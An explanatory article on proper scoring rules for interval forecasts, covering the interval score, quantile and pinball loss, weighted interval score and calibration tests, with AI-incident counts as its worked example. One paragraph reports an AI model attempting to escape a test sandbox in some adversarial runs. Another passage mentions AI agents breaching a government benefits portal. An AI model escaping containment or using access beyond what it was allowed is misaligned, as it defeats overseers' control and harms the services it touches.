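# Proper scoring rules for interval forecasts of hard-to-test risks

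## Interval forecasts and risks that are hard to test

An interval forecast gives a range for an uncertain quantity and the probability that the quantity falls within it, for example "between 2 and 9 incidents, 90%". *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) lists competitions on energy, retail sales and COVID-19 whose organisers asked for such forecasts. Organisers can compare or pay forecasters using a scoring rule, which turns the range and the outcome into a number. Scoring rules assume that the outcome becomes known and that everybody agrees on it. For some risks, including those from advanced AI, harm may be so rare, slow to come to light or hard to count that there is little or nothing to compare the range with.

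### Two experts, two ranges

Suppose two experts each give a 90% range for the number of serious AI incidents in the next calendar year, where "serious" means that an AI system contributed to at least one death. Expert A says "2 to 9" and expert B says "0 to 40".

The stated rate, here 90%, is the share of outcomes that a forecaster says her ranges will contain. Statisticians write it as 1 − α, where α is the share of misses she allows, here 0.10. Coverage is the share of outcomes that the ranges did contain. It is measured over a set of forecasts, because a single range either contains its outcome or misses it. If expert A gives fifty 90% ranges on various questions and 41 of them contain the outcome, her coverage is 82%. Calibration is the agreement between the stated rate and the coverage, and expert A's coverage is eight percentage points below her stated rate. Sharpness is the narrowness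 of the ranges. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. We can therefore see today that expert A is sharper than expert B, but we need many outcomes to find out whether either of them is calibrated.

A stated rate does not determine the range, because many ranges can hold 90% of a forecaster's belief. By far the most common choice is the central interval, which runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1 − α/2 quantile of her probability distribution. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the distribution lies. For a 90% range, the endpoints are the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles, so the forecaster thinks an outcome below her range is about as likely as one above it. Expert A's range follows if she expects five incidents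 on average and thinks that they happen independently of one another (the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts). Her range then holds about 93% of her belief, because whole numbers seldom allow exactly 90%. Brehmer and Gneiting also discuss the shortest range that holds the required probability and the range of fixed length that holds the most probability.

### Why coverage and width both fall short

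Coverage alone is a poor test because a forecaster can reach the target coverage without knowing anything. Nine ranges from zero to a billion and a tenth that cannot be right give 90% coverage. Gneiting and colleagues simulated four weather forecasters on 10,000 occasions, each time drawing a state of the atmosphere and then an outcome scattered around that state. One forecaster knew the current state and used it. Another ignored it and issued the long-run distribution every time. All four forecasters looked the same on a standard calibration check, which looks at where each outcome falls within the forecast distribution, even though the other two had errors built into their forecasts. The 90% ranges of the first two would both cover 90% of outcomes, but the informed forecaster's would be about 3.3 units wide and the other's about 4.7. Similarly, an expert on AI incidents who repeats the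 historical range every year may be perfectly calibrated and still add nothing to the record.

Scoring interval forecasts on width alone is worse than scoring them on coverage alone, because a forecaster could get the best score by giving a single number. *FinBench*, a 2026 benchmark for financial forecasts by AI agents, calls wide ranges "cowardice" and narrow ranges that miss the outcome "recklessness".

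Requiring the right coverage and then choosing the narrowest ranges can select the wrong forecasting method. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) showed this with a simulation in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. They generated a series whose spread changes from step to step and compared three ways of giving 95% ranges for the next value, with 100,000 ranges for each. The last column below gives the interval score, which is the width of a range plus a penalty that grows with the distance of a miss. Gneiting and Raftery report it as a negative reward, but the sign is reversed here so that lower is better.

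| How the forecaster sets the 95% range | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the spread at the current step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| The same range at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| The smallest average width that keeps 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

All three methods have the right coverage, and the one in the bottom row has the narrowest ranges. It achieves this perversely, by reporting a single point when the spread is greatest and covering the outcome would take a very wide range. It makes up the lost coverage in calm periods, when doing so adds little width. An expert who forecast AI incidents this way would give generous ranges in quiet years and a single number in the year when she knew least.

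Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, found a related problem in theory. Statisticians commonly judged an interval by adding a term for its size to a term for its coverage, and the best intervals under such a sum can behave paradoxically. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the width of her range, plus 10 if the outcome falls outside it. If Expert B honestly reports 0 to 40, her penalty is at least 40, but she can limit it to 10 by hiding her uncertainty and reporting the single number 15.

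### What "proper" means

A proper scoring rule removes that conflict. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe the setting as a small tournament: a forecaster issues a forecast, the outcome occurs, and she receives a penalty that depends on both. A rational forecaster chooses the report with the smallest penalty on average, where she takes the average over her own beliefs. The rule is proper if her honest report always has that smallest average. For ranges this reads

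E[S(R\*, Y)] ≤ E[S(R, Y)] for every range R,

where S is the penalty, Y is the outcome, R\* is the range that matches her belief, and E is the average under that belief. The rule is strictly proper if no other range does equally well. Brehmer and Gneiting use the word "consistent" for the same property when the report is a single feature of a belief, such as a quantile or a range, and they call a feature elicitable if some scoring rule makes its true value the unique best report. The central interval is elicitable, because it is a pair of quantiles and each quantile is.

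The inequality compares only averages, so in any one year a reckless range can score better than an honest one by luck. Those averages are calculated from the forecaster's own beliefs, so an honest expert with bad information will score badly, as she should. The inequality also assumes that she cares only about her expected score, which is a strong assumption if she has a reputation to protect or a cause to promote.

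Scoring rules began with yes-or-no events. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier (1950) with the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game, and McCarthy (1956) with the first clear statement of propriety. For ranges, Brehmer and Gneiting cite Aitchison and Dunsmore (1968) among the early work. Gneiting and Raftery trace the interval score to Dunsmore's work of 1968 and to Winkler (1972), who treated the choice of a range as a decision with a loss attached; many people still call it the Winkler score. Econometricians meanwhile tested coverage, but Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, complained that most of them checked only the overall share of hits, as if forecast errors had the same spread at all times. He built a framework for testing whether ranges are right given what the forecaster knew at each moment. The econometrician Francis Diebold, whose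 own paper on forecasts of whole distributions appeared next to Christoffersen's in the same journal, later wrote that Christoffersen had "cracked the interval forecast evaluation problem" and gave him much of the credit for the methods for whole distributions too (Diebold, 2018). Gneiting and Raftery then brought ranges into the general theory of proper scoring rules in a 2005 report that became their widely used 2007 journal article.

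### Outcomes and unobserved rates

Next year's number of serious incidents is an outcome that somebody can count at the end of the year. Nobody can observe the underlying rate, which is the average number of incidents per year that present conditions would produce if the year could run many times. If both experts knew that the rate was exactly five, an honest range for the rate would shrink to the single value 5, while the 90% range for the count would still be 2 to 9. One year's count is also weak evidence about the rate. Under the Poisson model, a year with six incidents has a probability of about 10% if the rate is four and about 12% if the rate is eight.

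A prediction interval is a range for an outcome, while a confidence interval is a range, computed from data, for a fixed but unknown quantity such as a mean. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) points out that scoring a confidence interval as if it were a prediction interval swaps what is fixed with what is random. Researchers can still calculate the score if they know the true value, as they do in benchmark tests. *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* (2025), for instance, applies Winkler's score to ranges for two parameters of extreme-event models, and compares each range with a true benchmark value. No such value exists for the rate of AI incidents.

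A range for a probability has the same defect, and it is easier to see. An expert might put the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2030 at "between 1% and 10%". By 2030 a catastrophe will have happened or not, and neither result is a probability that could fall inside or outside her range in any useful sense. Gneiting and colleagues' framework starts from a true distribution behind every outcome, but even there the distribution is hypothetical, and the evaluator has only forecasts and outcomes to work with.

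Repeating a test many times can make a range for a rate almost as easy to check as a range for a count. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, in 1.5% of test runs, according to the company's system card, as reported in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*. If a laboratory ran such a test 100,000 times, chance alone would seldom move the observed share by more than a tenth of a percentage point. But the result would apply only to that test. Anthropic stressed that the runs were adversarial and that the model could not complete the task in any other way, so the 1.5% figure does not carry over to ordinary use.

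### Four obstacles to testing

Forecasting only observable outcomes is therefore safer, but it does not guarantee that the forecasts can be tested. The outcome may be rare, delayed, disputed or incompletely measured, or precautions may prevent it.

When harms are rare, an evaluator has too few events to judge interval forecasts well. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents with AI models. Most of these are not known to have caused tangible harm, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). A forecaster of serious harm may therefore see repeated counts of zero, which do little to distinguish a good range from a lucky one. Coverage takes a long time to measure even for common events. An expert whose "90%" ranges contain only 70% of outcomes still has about a 15% chance of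 getting at least nine hits out of ten, and at one count a year, those ten outcomes take a decade to collect.

Reporting delays cause a different problem, because the evaluator may count incidents before all of them have been reported. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* recounts that OpenAI took 84 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that pays out health and social benefits, that OpenAI's agents had breached one of its portals. With that delay, a count made on December 31 would miss an incident from late November. Forecasts with long horizons are even harder to score. Mother Jones mentions warnings by current and former researchers that AI could lead to human extinction by 2030. Such a warning can't be scored before then, and if it came true, no one would be left to score it.

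Counts of AI incidents are already disputed and incomplete. The AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, holds 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, shows 435 for January 2026 alone. Much of the difference comes from how the incidents are collected. Human editors review each submission to the database, which makes the records better but slower to appear and tilts them towards English-language media, while the OECD's software gathers news reports automatically in many languages. A forecast of "300 to 400 incidents a year" could be right when scored against the database but far too low when scored against the monitor.

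Counts can also change within one source. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database's figures change continuously, including those for past years. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) gives 346 incidents for 2025 from the same database, while Stanford HAI gives 362. A forecast of "350 to 400" would contain only the Stanford figure. The companies are also looking into tens of thousands of cases, most of which are not public. Even when the facts are known, people can disagree on how to classify them. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI did not consider its agents' unexpected dealings with several US government websites to be breaches. Organisers can settle part of this in advance by specifying the source, the definition and the day of the count. The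 forecast is then about what that source will show on that day, which may not closely reflect the harm that people care about.

Prevention is the hardest of the four, because a good forecast may lead people to prevent the outcome needed to score it. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI is pausing the training of its most capable models until it has stronger safeguards, so nobody will learn how many incidents that training would have caused without the pause. Suppose an expert had forecast 10 to 30 incidents from the training, and her warning had led to the pause. If her question was how many incidents would occur, the answer is zero, and a scoring rule will rank her below a colleague who forecast none. If her question was how many would occur without the pause, her forecast can't be scored because there is no outcome to compare it with.

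## How the interval score is built

For a range from l to u with stated rate 1 − α and an outcome y, the interval score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × d,

where d is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the range, or zero if the outcome lies inside. Lower scores are better. For 90% ranges, α is 0.1 and 2/α is 20, so a miss by one unit costs as much as 20 extra units of width.

Expert A's range of 2 to 9 serious incidents scores 7 if six occur during the year. If 12 occur, that is three above her upper bound, and she scores 7 + 20 × 3 = 67. Expert B's range of 0 to 40 scores 40 in both cases. Expert A therefore beats expert B if the count is from 1 to 10 and loses otherwise.

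The single number 15, which worked well for expert B under a flat fine, is now a bad report. Its zero width adds nothing to her score, but each incident by which it is off adds a penalty of 20 points. If she expects to be off by ten incidents on average, her expected score is 200.

### Why the honest range is the best report

Suppose a forecaster with a 90% range considers raising her upper bound by one small step. The wider range adds one step to her penalty whatever the outcome. But if the outcome lies above the bound, it misses by one step less, which takes 20 steps off the penalty. Raising the bound therefore lowers her expected penalty if she thinks the outcome has more than a 1 in 20 chance of lying above it. She should raise it to her 0.95 quantile, the point with only 5% of her belief above it. The same reasoning puts her lower bound at her 0.05 quantile.

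Calculus gives the same answer for any stated rate. If f is the density of her belief about the outcome Y, her expected score is

E = (u − l) + (2/α) ∫ (l − y) f(y) dy + (2/α) ∫ (y − u) f(y) dy,

where the first integral runs over outcomes below l and the second over outcomes above u. Differentiating with respect to each bound gives

∂E/∂u = 1 − (2/α) P(Y > u),

∂E/∂l = −1 + (2/α) P(Y < l).

Both derivatives are zero when P(Y > u) = α/2 and P(Y < l) = α/2, which defines the central interval. The second derivatives, (2/α) f(u) and (2/α) f(l), are never negative, and neither bound appears in the other's derivative, so this interval minimizes her expected score. It is the only minimum if her density is positive around both quantiles.

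The derivation also explains the factor 2/α. If each unit of a miss is penalized m times as heavily as each unit of width, the best range leaves a probability of 1/m outside it on each side. A factor of 20 therefore elicits 90% ranges, 40 elicits 95% ranges and 200 elicits 99% ranges.

Brehmer and Gneiting state the result on the condition that the forecaster's belief has a finite mean. If she thinks that damage from AI could follow a distribution with a tail so heavy that its mean is infinite, she would expect an infinite penalty from every range she could report, and would have no reason under the score to prefer the honest one.

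### What a misreport costs

Suppose a forecaster's belief is a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Organisers ask her for a 90% range and she reports −k to k. Her expected score is

2k + 40 [φ(k) − k(1 − Φ(k))],

where φ is the normal density and Φ(k) is the probability of an outcome below k. Her honest range has k = 1.645.

| k | Share of her belief inside | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score | Excess over honest report |
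|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 2.00 | 3.33 | 5.33 | 29% |
| 1.28 | 80% | 2.56 | 1.90 | 4.46 | 8% |
| 1.645 | 90% | 3.29 | 0.84 | 4.13 | 0% |
| 2 | 95% | 4.00 | 0.34 | 4.34 | 5% |
| 2.5 | 99% | 5.00 | 0.08 | 5.08 | 23% |

A large misreport greatly worsens the expected score. Reporting the single number 0, for example, would raise it to 15.96, almost four times that of the honest range. Moderate misreports have little effect, because the derivatives are zero at the honest range and small departures from it hardly change the expected score. A forecaster who reports her 80% range as a 90% range doubles her chance of a miss but worsens her expected score by only 8%. Making the range too wide does less harm than making it too narrow. Adding about 0.36 to each side of the honest range worsens the expected score by 5%, while removing the same amount worsens it by 8%.

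She may not notice the loss, because in 80% of cases the outcome falls inside her narrower range and she scores 0.73 better than she would have with the honest one. In the 10% of cases where the outcome falls outside both ranges, she scores 6.57 worse. A forecaster with a reason to look confident therefore loses little on average by narrowing her ranges, and usually seems to gain.

The expected score also depends on how the 10% of probability outside the range is split between its two sides. A range from her 0.01 quantile to her 0.91 quantile also holds 90% of her probability, but its expected score is 4.57, 11% higher than the honest range's.

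### A sum of two quantile losses

The two derivatives do not interact because the score is really two scores added together, one for each bound. The score for a single quantile is called the quantile loss, or pinball loss. For a reported quantile x at level τ it is

QL(x, y) = (1{y ≤ x} − τ)(x − y),

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. For a 0.95 quantile, each unit by which the outcome exceeds the report costs 0.95, and each unit by which it falls short costs 0.05. The report should therefore be high enough that the outcome seldom exceeds it. At the median the two costs are equal, and the loss is half the absolute error.

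*Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) expresses the interval score as 2/α times the sum of the quantile losses of the two bounds. If 12 incidents occur, Expert A's lower bound of 2 is 10 below the outcome, which gives a loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Her upper bound of 9 is 3 below the outcome, which gives a loss of 0.95 × 3 = 2.85. The losses sum to 3.35, and multiplying by 2/α = 20 gives 67, the same score as before.

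Allen and colleagues also split the average interval score into three parts:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is the average score of a forecaster who always gives the long-run central interval. Discrimination is how much the best use of the information in the forecasts could improve on that score. Miscalibration is the part of that improvement that a forecaster loses because her intervals are not the ones her information supports.

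Gneiting and Raftery's simulation of three ways to set 95% ranges illustrates uncertainty, discrimination and miscalibration. Giving the same range at every step scored 16.09, which is the uncertainty. Using the current spread scored 9.55, so discrimination was about 6.54 and miscalibration was zero. The method with the smallest average width scored 10.64. Its discrimination is also 6.54, because the current state of the series can still be worked out from the centre of each range, and the remaining 1.09 is miscalibration. With real data nobody knows the best ranges for given information, so Allen and colleagues estimate them by a form of regression.

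### Other proper scores for the same range

Winkler's score is one member of a large family. Each quantile loss can measure distance on another scale, such as the logarithm or the square root, as long as the scale always increases with the outcome. If g is the scale, the loss becomes

(1{y ≤ x} − τ)(g(x) − g(y)).

Where g is smooth, the derivative of its expected value with respect to x is g′(x)(F(x) − τ), where F(x) is the forecaster's probability of an outcome at or below x. The scale appears only as a positive factor, so the derivative is zero at F(x) = τ whatever the scale, and the honest quantile remains the best report. A score for a central interval can use a different scale and weight for each bound:

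S = w₁ (1{y ≤ l} − α/2)(g₁(l) − g₁(y)) + w₂ (1{y ≤ u} − 1 + α/2)(g₂(u) − g₂(y)).

Cervera and Muñoz proved in 1996 that such scores are proper when the scales are linear, and asked whether any others were proper. In their 2005 report, Gneiting and Raftery proved that any non-decreasing scale works, but they did not know whether this family included every proper score. By 2020, Brehmer and Gneiting had built on work by Fissler and Ziegel to conclude that, under suitable technical conditions, essentially every strictly proper score for central intervals has this form.

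An organiser must therefore choose from the family, and Brehmer and Gneiting show when the choice comes down to Winkler's score. They consider three properties:

- Translation invariance means that adding the same number to the range and the outcome leaves the score unchanged. It makes no difference, for example, whether a forecast of a date counts years from 0 or from 2000.
- Positive homogeneity means that multiplying the range and the outcome by a constant multiplies the score by the same constant, as when a forecaster switches from kilometres to metres.
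- Symmetry means that flipping the signs of the range and the outcome leaves the score unchanged, so that misses above and below cost the same.

Their theorem shows that both scales must be linear if the score is translation invariant, or if it is positively homogeneous and differentiable. If the score is also symmetric, it must be Winkler's, apart from a constant factor and a term that depends only on the outcome, and neither affects which report is best.

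If the score is translation invariant, g₁ and g₂ must be straight lines. When the outcome falls exactly on the upper bound, that bound's loss is zero, and the score depends only on g₁(u) − g₁(l). The score must stay the same when the bounds and the outcome all shift by the same amount, so this difference can depend only on the distance u − l. Since g₁ never decreases, it must be a straight line. A similar argument applies to g₂, and symmetry then gives the two lines the same weight.

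Symmetry alone allows many more scores. Brehmer and Gneiting show that every symmetric score in the family is a weighted mixture of simple step-shaped scores. Winkler's score is the mixture with the weight spread evenly along the number line.

The theorem supports Winkler's score only as far as its conditions suit the question. Those conditions are reasonable for temperatures or dates. For incident counts, translation invariance means that a miss by ten receives the same penalty whether the upper bound was 5 or 5,000. An organiser who considers the first miss much more serious has no reason to want a linear scale.

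### The logarithmic version

The usual alternative measures distances in ratios, using the logarithm as the scale for both bounds. The score is then

log(u/l) + (2/α) log(l/y) if the outcome is below the range,

log(u/l) + (2/α) log(y/u) if the outcome is above it,

and log(u/l) alone if the outcome is inside. In base-10 logarithms, expert A's range of 2 to 9 has a width of 0.65, and an outcome of 12 brings her score to 3.15. A range of 20 to 90 with an outcome of 120 also scores 3.15, because every ratio is the same. Their ordinary interval scores are 67 and 670.

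The logarithmic version stays proper because the logarithm preserves order. If a forecaster thinks the outcome has a 5% chance of exceeding 9, she must also think its logarithm has a 5% chance of exceeding log 9. Taking the logarithm of each endpoint of her honest range therefore gives her honest range on the log scale, although forecasters may rank differently on the two scales.

Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, considered both versions for an app that scores each prediction people make as practice. He notes that the logarithmic score does not depend on the unit of measurement, so a forecaster gets the same points whether she gives her range in inches or miles. As a rule of thumb, he recommends the linear version when all answers are of similar size, such as years in the twentieth century, and the logarithmic version when answers are positive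 and span many orders of magnitude, such as the number of trees in the United States.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, ask language models for ranges on rough estimation questions, with answers written as powers of ten, and apply Winkler's formula to the exponents. For example, the reference answer for how many pennies would cover the state of Pennsylvania is 10¹³, so the exponent is 13. A 90% range of 11 to 14 would score 3, its width. A range of 10 to 12 would score 22, which is its width of 2 plus a penalty of 20 for missing the answer by 1. The method can handle extremely small quantities, since the dataset allows answers down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

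The plain logarithm does not work when the count can be zero. If the lower bound is zero, the ratio u/l is infinite, so expert B's range of 0 to 40 has infinite width. If the lower bound is positive and no incident occurs, the penalty is infinite. A forecaster who gives even a 0.1% chance to a year without incidents therefore has an infinite expected score whatever she reports, so an honest range scores no better in expectation than a dishonest one. This makes the plain logarithm unsuitable for rare harms, where zero may be the most likely count. Organisers can use log(1 + y) instead, which is finite at zero and still increasing, so the score stays proper. However, the score is then no longer independent of units, and the number 1 is an arbitrary choice that matters most when counts are small.

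Greenberg also found that users misunderstood both versions. They expected a score of zero for showing their ignorance with an extremely wide range, but such a range receives an extremely large penalty. An outcome in the middle of the range earns no more than one at its edge. A single terrible forecast can wipe out a long record of good ones. He concluded that a training app may sometimes have to give up propriety for usability. Doing so would be risky in a tournament where forecasters have money at stake and a reason to exploit the rule.

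### Which ranges a score can draw out

Besides central intervals, ranges of a fixed length are elicitable if the forecaster has to place them where they are most likely to contain the outcome. An organiser could ask, for instance, for the ten-unit range most likely to contain next year's losses from AI incidents. The score is −1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, with lower scores being better. The expected score is minus the probability of a hit, so the forecaster does best by reporting the most probable range. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that this is essentially the only strictly proper score for such ranges. Because the organiser sets the width, he learns where the forecaster expects the outcome but little about how uncertain she is.

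Many people would rather have the shortest range that holds 90% of the forecaster's belief, which can differ a lot from the central interval when the belief is lopsided. Suppose an expert thinks small losses are the most likely and larger ones steadily less so, following an exponential distribution with a mean of $5 million. Her central 90% interval runs from $0.26 million to $14.98 million, while her shortest one runs from zero to $11.51 million. If she reports the shortest range, her expected interval score is 21.51, which is worse than the 19.85 she would expect from the central one. The interval score is clearly the wrong rule for eliciting the shortest range, but for broad classes of belief no scoring rule can elicit it.

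Brehmer and Gneiting illustrate this with an example that they take from Frongillo and Kash. It uses two beliefs, here called P and Q, with a stated rate of 90%:

- P spreads 90% of the probability evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 10% evenly between 2 and 5. Its shortest 90% range is 0 to 1.
- Q spreads 90% of the probability evenly between 0 and 2, and the other 10% evenly between 2 and 5. Its shortest 90% range is 0 to 2.

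A forecaster might be almost sure of P but give Q a weight of 1%. Under her mixed belief, the range from 0 to 1 holds only 89.55%, less than the required 90%. Little probability lies between 1 and 2, so the shortest range that holds 90% runs from 0 to 2, where Q's share ends. The shortest range is 0 to 2 for every weight on Q above zero.

No score can make the shortest range the unique best report. If one did, 0 to 1 would have the better expected score under P, and 0 to 2 would have the better expected score under Q. The difference between the two expected scores under a mixture is the weighted average of the differences under P and Q, so it changes smoothly as the weight moves from P to Q. It must therefore be zero at some weight in between, where the two ranges tie. But the shortest range at that weight is 0 to 2, so its expected score should be strictly better, which contradicts the tie.

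Beliefs made of evenly spread blocks of probability are unusual, so Brehmer and Gneiting look for weaker conditions. They find that the shortest range is also not elicitable for classes of belief that include certain distributions with gaps on either side of that range, along with shifted, stretched and mixed versions of them. For counts, no score works for a class that contains all single-peaked distributions with their peak at a given value of 1 or more, which covers many plausible beliefs about incident numbers. They leave open whether a score exists for beliefs whose density is positive everywhere, including mixtures of normal distributions. These beliefs are common in practice, so a score may still exist for some useful models, but it isn't safe to assume that an existing score works.

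The seemingly looser request for "any range with 90% probability" also fails. Suppose two beliefs both give exactly 90% to the range from 0 to 10, while the range from 5 to 15 has 94% under one belief and 86% under the other. A strictly proper score must give 0 to 10 the better expected score under each belief, because 5 to 15 is wrong under both. The same must then hold under an equal mixture of the two beliefs. But 5 to 15 has exactly 90% under the mixture, so it is also correct there, and the two ranges should have the same expected score. Asking for "at least 90%" does not help either, according to a result that Brehmer and Gneiting cite from *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues, 2019).

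A 100% range runs from the smallest possible outcome to the largest. No score with finite values can elicit it, but Fissler and colleagues constructed strictly proper scores that can take infinite values. An infinite penalty for an outcome outside the range is logical, but it would make a tournament's results meaningless after the first miss.

Organisers who want honest ranges should therefore ask for two named quantiles, such as the 5% and 95% points, instead of "a 90% range". The problem is worse for confidence intervals for a fixed unknown quantity, which may have no proper score at all. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* assumes they have none, noting that closely related quantities are known not to be elicitable.

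### From one range to a whole distribution

A single range says nothing about where within it the forecaster expects the outcome. Organisers can learn more by asking for ranges at several stated rates, and the weighted interval score combines them into one number. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, define it for K ranges and a median m as

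WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½),

where ISₖ is the interval score of range k, whose stated rate is 1 − αₖ. The score is proper for any non-negative weights, because each part is proper by itself. The weights αₖ/2 cancel the factor 2/αₖ in the penalty, so that each range contributes the plain distance of a miss plus a small share of its width. Without them, a 98% range would contribute 100 points for each unit of a miss and could dominate the total.

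Suppose expert A adds a median of 5 incidents and a 50% range of 3 to 6 to her 90% range of 2 to 9. All three fit a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5. If 12 incidents occur, the parts of the score are as follows.

| Part of the forecast | Error or interval score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median 5 | 7 | 0.5 | 3.50 |
| 50% range, 3 to 6 | 27 | 0.25 | 6.75 |
| 90% range, 2 to 9 | 67 | 0.05 | 3.35 |

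The contributions add up to 13.60, and dividing by 2.5 gives a weighted interval score of 5.44. The score is in incidents, like an ordinary forecast error. It is lower than the median's error of 7 because the expert gets some credit for allowing that the count might be higher.

The weighted interval score is also the average of twice the quantile losses of all the reported quantiles. As the quantiles become more numerous and evenly cover the levels from 0 to 1, this average approaches the continuous ranked probability score, a standard proper score for whole distributions. Waghmare and Ziegel give its formula as

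CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

For every threshold x, the forecast implies a probability F(x) that the outcome will not exceed x. The formula squares the error of that probability, which gives the Brier score for whether the outcome exceeds x. It then adds up these scores over all thresholds.

For expert A's Poisson forecast and an outcome of 12, the continuous ranked probability score is 5.76. The score from two ranges and a median is within 6% of that, and the score from all 99 percentiles is 5.82. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States, asks for a median and 11 ranges with stated rates from 10% to 98%. Those would give 5.27, which is further from 5.76 than the two-range score is. Bracher and colleagues note that the Hub's version puts slightly more emphasis on ranges with high stated rates, because its outermost quantiles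 are closer together than the rest.

All these scores depend on the distance between forecast and outcome, which matters when an outcome surprises everybody. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. The outcome is 190, far above what either suggests. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome, favours the first forecast because its wider spread gave 190 slightly more probability. The weighted interval score, where lower is better, favours the second by 87.8 to 103.9 because its quantiles are closer to 190. Being closer is useful for planning hospital beds. But for a risk that matters mainly through its worst cases, an organiser may care more about which forecaster gave an extreme outcome more probability,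 and the weighted interval score can rank that forecaster lower.

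## Comparing forecasters who give ranges

A proper scoring rule gives an honest range the best expected score, but organisers usually have to rank forecasters whose ranges are all somewhat wrong. Propriety does not determine which of two wrong ranges should score better. Econometricians first approached the problem by testing each forecaster's record of hits, meaning outcomes that fell inside the range.

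### Testing a record of hits

Christoffersen's 1998 tests use only the sequence of a forecaster's hits and misses. If her 90% ranges are right given what she knew, each outcome has a 90% chance of falling inside its range, whatever happened before. Her hits and misses should therefore look like independent tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

The coverage test compares the stated rate p with the observed coverage p̂. For n₁ hits and n₀ misses, the statistic is

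LR = 2 [n₁ log(p̂/p) + n₀ log((1 − p̂)/(1 − p))],

where log is the natural logarithm. In a long record, a calibrated forecaster has only about a 5% chance of exceeding 3.84. A forecaster with 82 hits in 100 scores 5.9 and fails.

The independence test estimates the chance of a miss separately after a hit and after a miss, and checks whether the two differ by more than luck would explain. Suppose a forecaster has 90 hits in 100, but her ten misses come in a row. Her coverage statistic is zero, but her independence statistic is about 47, well above the same threshold of 3.84, because her misses are clustered.

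Neither test depends on the width of the ranges. The forecaster who gives nine absurdly wide ranges for every impossible one would pass both if she chose at random when to give the impossible one. The tests also don't distinguish outcomes above a range from outcomes below it, so ranges from the 0.01 to the 0.91 quantile pass as easily as central ones. Cooke's calibration statistic, part of a method for judging experts, does distinguish them. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) applied that method to epidemic models. Most importantly, the tests can't rank two forecasters who both pass or both fail.

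### When nobody knows the quantiles

Diebold credited Christoffersen with solving the problem of how to evaluate interval forecasts, but in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (2018), Askanazi, Diebold and two colleagues found comparing them much harder. They imagine an evaluator who has only two forecasters' long records of 90% ranges and the outcomes. One forecaster may have used her 5% and 95% quantiles as endpoints, while the other used a different pair.

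If both records pass Christoffersen's tests, the usual advice is to prefer the shorter ranges, which presumably reflect better information. Askanazi and colleagues derive this advice from a game in which the forecaster is penalized for the width of her range and an adversary sets the penalty for any shortfall in coverage. Since the adversary can set that penalty as high as he likes, she does best with the shortest range that has no shortfall. But real forecasters often fall short, and the rule gives every such record an infinite penalty, so it cannot rank a forecaster with 85% coverage above one with 60%.

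Askanazi and colleagues look for a score that balances a range's width against its coverage and is best, in expectation, for the shortest range with the right coverage. The evaluator must also be able to calculate it without knowing the true distribution or the forecasters' quantiles. None of the well-known candidates meets all these requirements in general.

The rule behind Casella and colleagues' paradox adds a fixed penalty for each miss to the width of the range. It can't reliably elicit 90% ranges because the right penalty depends on how uncertain the outcome is. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a forecaster's score is the width plus 9.7 for a miss, with lower scores being better. The best report is then the shortest 90% range. If the standard deviation is 2, the same penalty makes a 75% range the best report.

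Capping the penalty the adversary can set and measuring width in percentages does not remove the problem. For a normal distribution, lowering coverage from 95% to 94% shortens the range by about 4%. Askanazi and colleagues estimate that a penalty of 5% of the width for each missing percentage point is enough to discourage this. Other distributions need different penalties, and the evaluator does not know which distribution applies.

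Winkler's interval score avoids this difficulty, but it rewards the central range. Askanazi and colleagues give an example with an unknown share between 0 and 1 that is probably small (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 10). One forecaster correctly gives the shortest 75% range, which runs from 0 to 0.129. Another aims for the central 75% range but sets both ends too high, at 0.023 and 0.214. The second range is almost half as long again and covers only 70%, yet its expected score is better, at 0.26 against 0.29 (lower is better).

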